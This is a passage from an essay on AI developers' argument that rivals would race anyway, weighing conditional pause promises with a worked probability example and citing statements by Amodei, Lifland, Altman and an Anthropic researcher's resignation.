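The 50% is the figure that matters for their decision. The 95% is so high mainly because they expect to carry on, and they are using that expectation as a reason to carry on. Joyce warned against this reasoning, "I am likely to do it, so I should", and here the words "someone" and "anyway" disguise it. A listener can test for it by asking what the odds would be if the speaker stopped.

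A developer can also use its own expected weakness as an excuse, for example by saying that there is no point in promising to pause because it would drop the promise as soon as a rival caught up. This is an honest and useful warning to people who might rely on the promise. But a developer that uses it as a reason not to pause is treating its own future choices as though someone else would make them, which conflicts with White's limit on benefiting from one's own expected failings. When Anthropic writes that it "cannot" commit to its recommendations alone, it mostly gives the better reason, that pausing alone might make the world less safe. But it also describes its plans as those it "expect[s] to achieve" regardless of what others do, so its promises depend partly on a forecast of its own conduct.

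Even the sound version of the argument depends on numbers that developers seldom give. Suppose Larkfield puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it continues, 15% if it stops and its rivals don't, and 3% if they stop too. If q is the chance that they would follow its example, stopping leaves a risk of:

0.15 × (1 − q) + 0.03q = 0.15 − 0.12q

This is less than 10% if q is more than about 42%. So Larkfield has to forecast how its rivals would respond to a pause, not just judge whether they are racing now. Each company may be racing because it expects the others to, and if so, their current behavior is poor evidence of what they would do if one of them stopped. Pachocki believes the companies genuinely want to slow down.

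Recent events also suggest that slowing down alone is less damaging to a developer than the argument implies, at least for short periods. OpenAI paused in September and Anthropic has delayed its next model, and neither has obviously fallen behind. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the delay and the waiting period. But a delay of a few weeks is weak evidence about the effects of a pause of a year or more.

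The critics disagree about longer pauses too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is another conditional promise whose condition the company judges for itself. The forecaster Eli Lifland replies (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*) that the US should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. In his view, the US should resume only if China seems determined to race whatever happens, and then as slowly as it can without losing. He and Amodei both make forecasts about China, but Lifland thinks China's actions depend partly on what the US does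 first. He also thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead, so racing carefully wouldn't be enough.

Others reject the argument from inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September rather than contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Anthropic can presumably replace one researcher, so the argument implies that his leaving was pointless. He seems to have thought that what others would do in his place didn't settle what he should do.

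A developer that races only because its rivals do can show this by promising to stop if they stop. The promise would have few drawbacks for the developer, apart from the difficulty of checking that its rivals had stopped, and would give them a reason to make the same promise. The shared limits that Altman and Brockman propose could lead to something like this. Anthropic comes close in its policy, where it promises to match its rivals' precautions if all those rivals can make a strong case for safety, but it doesn't promise to stop building if they stop.
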